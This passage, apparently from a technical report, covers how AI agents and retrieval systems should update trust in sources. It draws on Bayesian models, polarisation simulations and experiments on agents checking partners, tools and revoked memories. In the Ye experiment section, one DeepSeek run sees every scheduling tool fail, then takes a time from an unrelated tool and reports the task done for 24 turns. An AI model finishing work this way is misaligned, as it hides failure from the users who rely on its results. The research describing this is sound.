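The two probabilities add up to 0.18, so the probability that the source is reliable falls from 80% to 0.08/0.18 = 44%. The claim is true in all of the first case and a tenth of the second, so its probability rises to (0.08 + 0.01)/0.18 = 50%. These results are the same even if the claim is true, because the system cannot yet verify it.

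The source loses more trust if it keeps reporting surprising things. The table shows how much trust remains after the source reports up to three separate claims that nobody checks.

| Claims reported | Each seemed 10% likely | Each seemed 50% likely | Each seemed 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 44% | 80% | 88% |
| 2 | 14% | 80% | 93% |
| 3 | 3% | 80% | 96% |

Three scoops in a row would almost destroy this system's trust in a newspaper. A source that repeats what the system already believes would gain trust, even if both were wrong.

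Evidence from elsewhere can restore lost trust. If a perfect check shows that the first surprising claim is true, trust in the source rises from 44% to 89%, above where it started. If the claim instead passes the imperfect checker assumed in the previous section, which catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of true claims, trust rises to 73%. If a second source of the same kind independently reports the same claim, belief in the claim rises to 90% and trust in the first source returns to 80%. A third such report raises trust in the first source to 88%.

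People's trust seems to follow a similar path. In an experiment, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model, including the initial fall in trust when a source reports something unlikely.

The recovery requires that the later sources be independent and that the system keep a record of which reports lowered its trust in the source. A real system may not meet these conditions. If it stores only a score of 44%, it has no way to determine which later discoveries should raise the score again.

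### When the loss is deserved

A system can be right to lower its trust in a source after a surprising report. Suppose it considers each of 1,000 claims 10% likely, 100 of them are true, and one source reports on each claim. Perfectly reliable sources cover 800 of the claims and confirm the 80 that are true. Sources that guess cover the other 200 and confirm 100 of them by chance. Reliable sources therefore cover 80% of the claims but make only 80 of the 180 confirmations, or 44%. Lowering trust after a confirmation is right on average, although the reliable sources behind those 80 confirmations don't deserve to lose it.

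Now suppose the system's beliefs are out of date, and half of the claims it considers 10% likely are true. The reliable sources confirm 400 claims and the guessing sources confirm 100. The system still lowers its trust to 44%, but this time the loss is undeserved because 80% of the confirmations come from reliable sources.

Whether a loss of trust is deserved therefore depends on how accurate the system's own beliefs are. A language model's beliefs are least reliable about things that changed after its training. In the earlier parking example, if a model had learned the old fee, the city's correct notice would conflict with its beliefs and the travel blog's outdated guide would match them. Expectation-based updating would then lower the model's trust in the city and raise its trust in the blog.

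Bovens and Hartmann's model treats a reliable source as one that never errs, so a single proven error reduces trust to zero. This is a weakness when scoring real sources. The source in the running example made 10 errors in 200 claims and would have lost all trust at the first error.

### Olsson's model and its shortcut

Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian simulation model of group deliberation and polarization*, avoids this problem by allowing every reliability between 0 and 1. A value below one half describes a source that is wrong more often than right. Trust is a curve over these values, like the Beta distribution described earlier, and T is its average. When the source reports that a claim is true, the model updates belief in the claim with the background section's formula, using T as the source's reliability. If P was the belief before the report, the model also multiplies the weight of each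 possible reliability x by

x × P + (1 − x) × (1 − P)

and rescales the curve. When P is above one half, high values of x gain weight and trust rises. When P is below one half, trust falls.

The model applies these two formulas after every report and uses the results as the starting point for the next. This saves effort, but it ignores the link that has formed between trust and belief. The source is probably good if the claim is true and probably bad if it is false. The table shows the effect for a source with an average trust of two thirds, as in the simulations below. The system initially considers the claim 10% likely, and the source reports it three times, each time from fresh evidence.

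| Reports | Trust, step by step | Belief, step by step | Trust, full calculation | Belief, full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 10% | 67% | 10% |
| 1 | 55% | 18% | 55% | 18% |
| 2 | 47% | 21% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 41% | 19% | 49% | 31% |

With the shortcut, the second report pushes trust below 50%, so the third report counts as evidence against the claim. More good evidence then makes the system's belief less accurate. The full calculation, which considers all the reports together, keeps raising belief in the claim. To redo this calculation, a system needs to store the individual reports, not just two running numbers.

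### What happens in simulations

In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) tested whether Olsson's step-by-step method makes beliefs more accurate. Each simulated agent received ten reports about one claim from one source. Some agents updated their trust, while others kept it fixed at 66%.

Von Sydow and colleagues report that agents that updated their trust in a source did about as well as agents that did not, and slightly worse when the source was right much more than half the time. Neither kind coped with a source that was usually wrong. An agent that starts with moderate trust takes a run of consistent reports as a sign that the source is reliable, although a consistent liar would produce the same run.

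Updating worked better when the agents started with accurate background knowledge about how often similar claims are true. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018) also finds that updating fails under unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess if background knowledge is accurate enough.

The method has a further drawback when agents talk to one another. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated networks of 30, 60 and 90 agents over 50 rounds. The agents received evidence from the world about a single claim, and told their neighbours their opinion when they were confident. Once again, updating trust made little difference to accuracy, but it made the groups more likely to polarise, meaning that at least one agent became more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another more than 99.9% sure that it was false. Agents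 that kept their trust fixed and did not communicate never polarised. Updating and communication could each cause polarisation, the two together could cause more than the sum of their separate effects, and larger networks made it worse.

In a team of AI agents, two copies of the same model could therefore end up with opposite views of the same source only because they read things in a different order.

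Philosophers disagree about whether such polarisation is rational. Olsson concludes that even ideally rational inquirers will predictably polarise under realistic conditions. *Why Bayesian agents polarize* attributes the effect to expectation-based updating combined with the possibility that a source is biased. In the 2024 simulations, agents with fixed trust also polarised once they communicated, which suggests that neither factor is necessary. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable polarisation is irrational under standard Bayesian assumptions, no matter how people distribute their trust. Roughly, an agent that can foresee where its opinion will end up should already have moved there. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, but only without those assumptions.

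Taking the shortcut into account resolves part of the disagreement. Von Sydow and colleagues call Olsson's agents "naive" Bayesians because the agents update step by step and treat their sources as independent. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what an ideal reasoner would do, but it may be a good guide to how a system behaves if it keeps only a trust score and a current opinion.

### The case for judging by expectation

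The main argument for expectation-based updating is that there is often no alternative. As Hahn and colleagues point out, a court usually hears a witness speak about one event and has no record of past testimony. The plausibility of the story is then one of the few clues to the witness's reliability. A retrieval system has the same problem when a new website makes a claim about this morning's news.

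People also judge a source by whether its claims match what they already believe. In the experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants raised their opinion of a source after it made a claim they expected. This shows that the strategy comes naturally to people, but not that it works.

Speed is a better argument for updating trust. In simulations by von Sydow and colleagues, 50 agents drew on evidence that was right 66% of the time. After about 20 rounds, agents that both communicated and updated their trust were closest to the truth on average. Later, communicating agents with fixed trust overtook them, because some of the updating groups had split into opposing camps. Being right early can matter more than being right in the end, for example when the claim is that there is a tiger in the forest. The researchers could not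 agree among themselves on how to interpret the result.

They also raise the problem that outcome-based updating assumes the outcome is certain. A verification agent's verdict is a belief based on other sources that the system has to trust. The two methods therefore differ only in degree. A verdict based on an official filing is close to an outcome, while one based on the model's memory is close to an expectation.

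These arguments support using expectations when nothing better is available and the system's beliefs on the subject are good, but they don't support giving a guess the same weight in the record as a proper check. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, show how much feedback helps. Their participants heard from a news station's panel of five experts, then had to work out which of two policies was better for an imaginary planet. At some stations each expert was right 75% of the time, at others 50% or 25%. Experts at a fourth kind of station were excellent at recognising one policy when it was better, but no better than chance at recognising the other.

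When participants learned the right answer after each round, they could generally tell the kinds of station apart, and they learned to reverse the advice of the station that was usually wrong. Olsson's simulated agents, which got no such feedback, couldn't do that. With noisier feedback, people still learned but had trouble noticing the biased station. A verification agent with a high error rate may likewise notice that a source is poor but miss that it is biased.

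### Separating surprises from errors in the record

In a verification agent's log, a surprising claim can easily end up as an error. Suppose the source in the running example is still right 95% of the time, and a tenth of its true claims surprise the agent. The agent recognises every real error, but it also wrongly marks half of the surprising true claims as false. The log then shows an accuracy of

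0.95 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.5) = 90%

An election or a war breaks out of the usual pattern of news, and the surprising share of true claims rises to 30%. The log now shows

0.95 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.5) = 81%

This looks almost the same as the real drop to 80% in the running example and could set off the same alarm, even though the source is as reliable as ever.

The agent can distinguish the two cases if it records how it judged each claim. It then calculates separate accuracy figures for claims it checked against outside evidence and claims it judged by plausibility. If the figure for claims judged by plausibility falls while the other stays at 95%, the source has probably become more surprising but no less accurate. If both fall, the loss of trust is more likely to be deserved. Among 40 checked claims, the agent should expect about two errors from a source that is right 95% of the time and eight from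 one that is right 80% of the time.

This comparison can fail if the source has become careless only about new events, for which outside evidence doesn't exist yet. The agent can log surprising claims as not yet verifiable and check them again after a few weeks, when official figures or other reporters' accounts may have appeared. It then raises its trust in the source if a surprising claim proves true, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model, and lowers it if the claim was invented.

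### How AI agents treat a partner that fails

The philosophical models describe how a system could update its trust. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how often language models pay to check a partner's work in practice.

In Chen's game, four agents each know the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes if one of them submits all four answers correctly. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer but can't see the answer itself. It can pay a coin to solve a teammate's puzzle and check. An agent that submits a wrong answer dies, and if nobody submits in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random. The model under test played three of the agents. Chen scripted the fourth, deciding in advance when it would be wrong.

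Some models are more cautious than others from the start, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that couldn't remember earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first of 11 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
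| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When their partner was always right, the four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%, and the other two cut it by much less. One error at the start affected Gemini 3.1 Pro most. It kept checking the partner as much as it checked a stranger, even though the partner got the next ten games right. The early error did not change Sonnet's average. When the partner got three games right and then failed twice in a row, Opus raised its checking to 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet to 2.9.

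After the early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 7% when it had no memory of earlier games. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3% to 28%. For Opus and Sonnet, it stayed at about 25%, an even split among the four agents, which Chen interprets as suspicion of the whole team. But Opus's share was only 12% when the partner was always right, so the failure did draw its attention to that partner, though most of its checks still went to teammates that had done nothing wrong. A retrieval system would make a similar mistake if one bad article made it distrust every site of the same type.

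The models also aimed more of their later checks at a partner whose two failures came in a row. When the partner failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at it, compared with 24% when the failures came in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. A simple count of errors would give the same trust in both cases, and a forgetting factor would give less trust in the second case, because one of the failures is more recent. Chen suggests that the models carry a short story about each partner, and that two failures in a row make the story about the partner, named D, "D is unreliable".

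A bad start may explain part of this effect. When the two adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5 instead, Opus aimed 27% of its checks at the partner, less than when the failures were spread out. That average includes the three games before anything went wrong, so it understates the share of checks aimed at the partner afterward, but it still makes the comparison less clear.

Checking too much also hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and scored the worst in every version of the game, and 99% of its agents' deaths happened because nobody submitted an answer. The game penalizes waiting by design, so this result doesn't show that heavy checking is harmful elsewhere. Each model also had only 5 to 10 runs per failure pattern, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

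### Tools that stop working without notice

Chen's agents could choose how closely to watch a partner but couldn't replace it. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) studied agents that had alternatives. The test draws on a psychological card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changes without warning.

In Ye's experiment, an AI assistant handled 90 scheduling requests in a row, using three groups of five equivalent tools for finding a meeting time. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned only a failure message. The working group changed after turn 15 and could change again after turns 40 and 65. At each of these two later points, Ye split the series into versions where the working group stayed the same, changed back to an earlier one, or changed to another. Ye ran 16 series per model.

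The table gives the share of tool calls that went to the working group between turns 41 and 65.

| Model | Back to the group that worked first | No change | On to a group that had never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 82% | 40% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 70% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 52% | 25% |

All four models did worst when the working tools were ones that had never worked before. MiMo's 82% is less impressive than it looks, because the model had never fully stopped using the first group of tools after they failed, and those tools happened to start working again.

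One of DeepSeek's runs shows how an agent can ignore an obvious failure. It settled on the first group of tools early and stuck with it through both changes. At turn 41 it called two tools from that group, and both failed. It noted "All failed", then took a meeting time from a time zone tool, drafted the email and finished. It did the same for the next 24 turns without trying another group. In a small follow-up test, changing the failure message to say that a tool was temporarily unavailable barely improved DeepSeek's or GPT-5.5's scores.

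Ye's overall score multiplies together the share of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that always split its calls equally between the working group and one other would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 after three changes, even if it completed every task. GPT-5.5 behaved roughly this way. It usually called the working tools along with others, so it scored only 0.14 on average but completed between 69% and 100% of tasks, depending on the sequence of changes.

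Ye then added an instruction to keep using the tool that had just succeeded and to switch to another group as soon as it failed.

| Model | Score without the instruction | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The instruction helped the two more capable models a lot but barely helped the others. For GPT-5.5, much of the gain came from dropping unnecessary calls, since it had usually been calling the working tools already. The extra calls also offered some protection, so they may be worth making when tools are unpredictable.

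The instruction to leave after one failure would be a bad rule for documents. Ye's tools either always worked or never did, so one failure proved that a tool was broken. But a source that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20 claims, so a system that left at the first error would soon abandon its good sources.

### Checks that can't change the decision

Both experiments measure how agents react to failure, but a reaction can go in the right direction and still be too strong. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best choice exactly. In each, a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on it, check it, help it or take over. The prompt states the probabilities and costs, and the best choice is the one with the lowest expected cost over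 the remaining stages.

GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, or 96.9%. The other six models did so in 57% to 82% of scenarios. So a language model can make good decisions about trust, at least when it knows the odds and the costs.

Most of the other models tested too often. In 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before starting work, and in 32 of them the best choice was not to test. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been useless even if free.

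A check has value only if its result could change what the system does. Suppose that relying on a false claim causes a loss of 10 and leaving a claim out causes a loss of 3. Using a claim that is 80% likely to be true causes an average loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the system should use it. A perfect check would let the system leave out the claim when it is false, which reduces the average loss to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so a check is worth at most 1.4. But a weaker check might only move the probability to 75% or 85%. The system should use the claim whenever the probability is above 70%, so it would use it either way, and the weaker check has no value for this decision.

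A check may still be worth making for what it reveals about the source. Some models missed this kind of benefit. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice had a slightly higher initial cost but revealed which partner was good. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the option with the lower initial cost in all 15 and Sonnet in 14, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In one scenario, a model could follow one adviser's route or reserve both advisers' routes. Reserving both had a slightly lower initial cost (1.837 against 1.860), but the result showed only that at least one route had worked. Its total cost over all three stages was higher (9.282 against 8.681). An assistant that blends two sources into one answer has the same difficulty, because a good answer doesn't show which source made it good.

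Chu and Huang also compared how models acted after a partner's success and after its failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sonnet and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly changed or kept their choice in all 36 pairs of histories, but Sonnet made the best choice in both histories in only 86% of the pairs. In one pair, the best response was an ordinary contract after a success and a contract with performance incentives after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet learned from the evidence but were one step too cautious both times, choosing the incentives after a success and an even more protective contract after a failure.

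In a smaller test, giving the models the exact probability that each partner was good, based on everything seen so far, did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. So even a perfectly calibrated trust score may not help much if a language model has to decide how to act on it. Where the losses from wrong decisions are known, ordinary software can do that calculation.

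### From partners and tools to documents

These three experiments apply only partly to documents. A broken tool in Ye's test immediately returned a failure message, whereas a false article looks like a true one. If agents keep using a tool that returns failure messages, they are unlikely to abandon a bad document source unprompted. Ye's results therefore probably understate the problem of stale trust for documents, although the exact percentages depend on having three interchangeable groups of tools.

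Chen's game is closer to what a retrieval system faces, because the partner's errors were hidden and checking had a price. But an agent in the game could settle any doubt by solving a simple sum, while checking a claim about a war or a medical treatment takes longer, costs more and often ends without a clear answer. The finding most likely to apply to retrieval is that models keep a general impression of a partner, which depends on the order and grouping of failures as well as their number. Prose notes about a website in an agent's memory could distort the site's record in the same way, which is a reason to keep the counts in a database.

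Chu and Huang's scenarios give models the odds and costs that a real system would have to estimate, so a system reading the open web will usually make worse decisions than their results show.

None of the three experiments tests the danger described at the start of this section. The models had no prior information about a teammate's hidden puzzle or which calendar tool would work, so the teammate or tool could not lose trust by contradicting them. But documents often contradict what a model learned in training. A direct test would give a model two equally accurate sources, one reporting facts it already knows and the other reporting changes since its training, and compare how much it trusts each.

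## Acting when a source has lost credibility

Suppose checks against outside evidence confirm that the source in the running example is now right only 80% of the time. The system can give the source's claims less weight, or accept them only when an independent source agrees. It can also quarantine the source, so that it keeps reading and checking the source but leaves its claims out of answers. Or it can drop the source. Whichever option it chooses, the system still has to deal with the conclusions it drew from the source before it noticed the change.

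### What each response costs

Lowering a source's weight takes no extra work, and it matters when sources disagree. Suppose the source reports that a claim is true, and a second source, which is right 85% of the time, reports that it is false. If the claim started at even odds, a system that still trusts the first source at 95% gives the claim a probability of 77%. At 80% trust, the probability falls to 41%, so the system now favors the second source's report. But if no other source covers the question, the system includes the claim in its answer whatever weight it gives the source.

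Whether to do more depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose we assign a loss of 20 to a wrong claim in an answer, 1 to a check and 3 to leaving out a true claim. If checks are perfect, the average loss per claim is as follows.

| Reliability of the source | Use claims unchecked | Check every claim | Drop the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.85 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
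| 20% | 16.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

If using a false claim loses 20 points, leaving out a true one loses 3, and checking a claim loses 1, then checking breaks even when 95% of a source's claims are true. At 80%, using an unchecked claim loses 4 points on average, so the system should check every claim it can. Dropping the source loses the least only if fewer than a third of its claims are true. When a claim can't be checked, using it is better than leaving it out only if the source is more than 87% reliable, so at 80% the system should leave it out.

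In general,

break-even reliability = 1 − (cost of a check / cost of a wrong claim)

If using a wrong claim is twice as bad as having to check a claim, the system can use unchecked claims from any source that is right more than half the time. If it is 1,000 times as bad, as a wrong drug dose might be, the source would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

Requiring a second source is a weaker check than full verification, but it may take less work. Suppose the second source is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the first. Of 100 yes/no claims from a first source that is right 80% of the time, the second confirms 72 true ones and 2 false ones, and wrongly contradicts 8 true ones. The average loss is (2 × 20 + 8 × 3)/100 = 0.64, plus whatever finding the second source adds. This beats a full check if finding it adds less than 0.36. If the second source copied its claims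 from the first, it confirms all 20 false ones and the loss goes back to 4.

Quarantining a source takes a little more work than dropping it, because the system must keep checking it. But the system can then notice if the source recovers or if the alarm was a mistake.

False alarms may outnumber real ones. An agent that checks one claim a day from each of 1,000 sources, with one false alarm per 2,600 checks, gets about 140 false alarms a year. If 20 of the sources go bad that year, only one alarm in eight is real. The agent can follow each alarm with 40 more checks of that source and treat six or more errors as confirmation. At the error rates given earlier for such batches, this would clear all but about 2 of the 140 good sources and confirm about 17 of the 20 bad ones. Until those checks are done, the agent should respond only in ways that are easy to undo, such as checking the source more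 often and giving it less weight.

### Finding the conclusions to repair

If the agent checks one claim in ten, about 360 claims arrive during the delay of 36 checks. About 72 of them are wrong, compared with an expected 18 at the old reliability. The agent will have caught about 7 of these errors, leaving about 65 among the 324 unchecked claims. Checking those claims takes 324 checks and could prevent losses equivalent to about 1,300 checks, as long as nobody has acted on the errors yet.

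To find the claims it needs to recheck, the system must have stored each one with its source and date. Without the dates, it would have to recheck everything the source ever supplied. The system must also have recorded which conclusions depend on each claim, or it could correct a claim and leave the advice based on it unchanged.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says that a memory should record how the system came to retrieve a fact, how long the fact is valid and whether anything conflicts with it. *TRACE* (2026) keeps separate records of where a statement came from, what later invalidated it and what it supports. A booking confirmation, for example, remains authentic after the customer cancels, so a record of its origin can't show whether the booking is still valid.

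### Withdrawing a conclusion when its support goes

Programs have handled this kind of repair since the 1970s. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a component that records a program's reasons for its beliefs, so that the program can revise those beliefs when it finds a contradiction. The system marks a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" if none does.

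Suppose an assistant has noted that a day's parking costs $24, because a travel blog gives the fee as $3 an hour and the car park is open for eight hours. If the system stops trusting the blog, it looks for another justification for the note. If the city's own notice also gives $3 an hour, the system keeps the note. Otherwise it marks the note as no longer believed and repeats the check for the trip budget that relied on it. The outline in *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* requires the new justification to be well-founded, meaning it can't depend on the belief it is supposed to support. Without this rule, two notes could keep supporting each other after the system had stopped trusting their only real source.

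A claim marked "out" is unsupported but may still be true. Language models tend to confuse unsupported with false. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten openly available models to choose a candidate who had priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody did. The researchers then withdrew the priority and asked again. When someone else had the highest score, the models answered correctly 93.1% of the time. When the same candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same, they were right only 46.7% of the time. Letting them reason briefly first raised this to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added only 3 percentage points on average across four such tasks. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so leading commercial models may do better. However, ordinary software can follow Doyle's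 rule without error if the justifications are on record.

### How much to record

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions based on them. The researchers corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived. The assistant answered 90.7% of later questions correctly when the outdated conclusions stayed in memory, and 99.6% when the researchers removed them. The longer a correction was delayed, the more conclusions the assistant had drawn from the error. Recording every fact that each conclusion depends on is safe but leads to unnecessary work.

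Yet only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed to change. A conclusion that requires only A or B still holds if A turns out to be false but B is true. Chae and colleagues had a language model note which facts materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, its notes covered only half of all dependencies but were enough to find at least 95% of the conclusions that had become wrong. An equally long list of randomly chosen dependencies was enough to find about two thirds. The notes worked because they nearly always included enough facts to guarantee the conclusion on their own. The saving disappears when every step is essential, as in a chain of lookups where each answer determines the next question.

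Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested a harder case, in which the agent hears only about the original source of the trouble. An agent remembers that a software library passed its security check. Many conversations later, a user mentions that somebody has revoked a signing key. The library depends on a model signed with that key, but nothing in the agent's note or the user's message links the two. An agent that stored its memories as separate facts published 62% of the items whose support had failed in this way. The researchers' system, Tether, stores each verdict with the exact versions it depends on, and shows the verdict as unsettled if any of them fails. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of such items and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

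A simpler rule, which cancelled every stored verdict after any failure, was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. The simpler rule may suit a system with poor records, because Tether relies on having information about the dependency when it stores the verdict. When users mentioned dependencies in separate conversations, Tether's failure rate rose to between 9% and 22%.

### What current memories do

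Many agent memories don't reliably withdraw even a revoked fact, let alone its consequences. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five of them an old policy and the new one that replaced it. In one case, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one forbade this.

| Memory system | What it did with the old policy |
|---|---|
| Graphiti | Kept it with an end date, but still returned it by default |
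| Zep | Marked parts of it as revoked, but returned them without the mark |
| mem0 | Withheld it if the update came with an expiry date, but did not mark it if the change was only described in text |
| langmem | Overwrote it in some scenarios but not in others |
| cognee | Deleted and reloaded its material without comparing individual facts |

Two of the systems returned both policies but always ranked the old one higher. Agents then took the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials.

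Deleting old facts would stop the system from using them, but it would also destroy the history that a repair needs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, instead keep the facts and use four labels: active, needs verification, historical only and superseded. If a hotel sells out, the old note about free rooms becomes superseded and a claim based on it needs verification, but the system can still report what it had on record last week. In their test of 300 questions, passing the labels on to dependent notes cut wrong answers from 11 to 3, too small a difference to rule out chance. The "needs verification" label suits a source whose accuracy has slipped to 80%, because most of its claims are still true. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) withdraws every affected item at once, then puts back only those that pass validation. This is safer where errors have serious consequences, but the system can't use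 the good conclusions until it has finished validating.

### What happens after a scientific retraction

Scientific retractions are a long-running test of these ideas. Journals publish retraction notices and public databases list them, but most later work ignores the notices. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction, and found that only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found that 53% of a random sample of retracted papers had at least one citation dating from a year or more after retraction.

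Retraction may still reduce a paper's citations even when they keep rising, because they might otherwise have risen more. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared retracted papers with similar unretracted ones and found that highly cited papers lost the most citations. But Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports that citations to 172 papers by one nutrition researcher rose and fell in much the same way whether or not a journal had flagged the paper. The notices came five years after publication on average, about when citations would have peaked anyway.

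Many authors don't know that articles they cite have been retracted, but telling them has had little effect on later citations. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited any of 7,958 retracted articles. Of those who answered a survey question, 81% had not known about any of the retractions in the email. Over the following year, these articles gained citations at about the same rate as 7,963 others whose citing authors got no email. This may be because new citations often come from people who had never cited the article before and so received no warning.

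The damage also reaches work that relied on the papers. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 847 medical reviews that had included retracted trials in their calculations. They repeated 3,902 of the calculations without those trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of cases and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Reviews with distorted conclusions had informed 157 guideline documents. As in Chae and colleagues' simulation, most conclusions held, but finding out which ones required redoing the work.

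Few authors correct work that relied on a retracted source, even after being alerted. *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, covers 86 reviews and guidelines that cited retracted trials. A year after the researchers contacted their authors, only nine of these publications had a correction. The researchers recommend marking such publications until their authors resolve the problem. An agent's memory could automatically add a "needs verification" label to entries that rely on a retracted source.

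An AI system has to look up whether a paper has been retracted, because its language model seldom knows. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on 161 well-known retracted articles, and they answered that 82% to 88% of them had not been retracted. Web access alone is not enough. In mid-2025, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues) tested nine free AI tools with five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles, while three tools made for researchers did not get all five right for any article.

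A status label helps a great deal when the system can see it. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European law. The models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version had its date and the corrected one was labelled as corrected, the four larger models picked it 99% to 100% of the time.

### Probation and the way back

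An AI system should let a source regain lost trust. It can put the source on probation, checking every claim at first, then half of them, and returning to the usual one in ten as the results improve. It should start a new record at the estimated date of the change, so that the old successes and the bad period don't distort the result.

Recovery takes longer to detect than decline, even with the same standard of evidence, because a correct claim is much weaker evidence of a good source than an error is of a bad one. If the CUSUM from the earlier section runs in reverse, each correct claim adds 0.17 to the score and each error subtracts 1.39. For a source that is back at 95%, the score rises by an average of about 0.09 per check and takes about 53 checks to reach 5, compared with about 36 to detect the original decline.

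Some designers make recovery slower still, and the relative losses can justify this. If the system lifts its checks while the source is still at 80%, it loses 4 per claim instead of 1. If it keeps checking a source that has returned to 95%, it loses nothing extra, because 95% is the break-even point. Leaving that source out of answers loses 2.85 per claim instead of 1, so a long period of extra checks is easier to defend than a long exclusion. Slow recovery also deters a source that would otherwise alternate between honest and dishonest periods.

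Slow recovery of trust can punish honest sources for ordinary errors. Suppose a system subtracts 10 points of trust for every error and adds 1 point for every correct claim. A source that is right 95% of the time gains an average of 0.45 points per claim and eventually reaches the maximum score. A source that is right 90% of the time loses an average of 0.1 points per claim and eventually reaches the minimum, where the system treats it like a source that is always wrong. Language models may add to the problem, since some of those in Chen's game still showed distrust long after a single early failure.

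A designer can get most of the benefit without this distortion by estimating reliability the same way whether it rises or falls, and applying the caution only when deciding how to treat the source. For example, the system could start checking every claim when the estimate falls below 90% and stop only when it rises above 95%.

### Trust earned on small matters

A seller on an online marketplace can build up a good record with many cheap sales and then cheat on an expensive one. Similarly, a source can be accurate about hundreds of trivial facts and then make one false claim that matters. If every claim counts equally, the source's accuracy rate barely falls, since 200 true claims and one false one still give 99.5%.

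Mittal treats reputation as a repeated game, in which a source no longer benefits from overclaiming once the expected loss exceeds the one-off gain. If a good reputation will bring a source 50 in future benefits, the source still comes out ahead from a deception that gains it 100. The system can reduce the gain by limiting how much depends on any one source, or increase the loss by requiring a deposit that the source forfeits after a proven falsehood. The argument also requires identities to last, because a source that can return under a new name has little to lose.

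The cost rule from the start of this section also protects the system, because it requires checks on high-stakes claims even when the source has a perfect record. If an error in a claim would cause a loss of 1,000, the break-even reliability is 99.9%. A source that has been right on all 200 of its past claims has a Wilson lower bound of only 98.1%, so the system would still check the claim. The source would need about 3,800 correct claims in a row before the system could skip the check.

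The system can also weight each result by what was at stake. If the 200 true claims had a stake of 1 each and the false one had a stake of 500, the weighted score is 200/700, or 29%. Keeping a separate score for each subject, as Jlassi and colleagues' system does, also limits the damage. These defences don't depend on the source's motives, so they work even when a new owner takes over an honest site.

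### Mistakes and appeals

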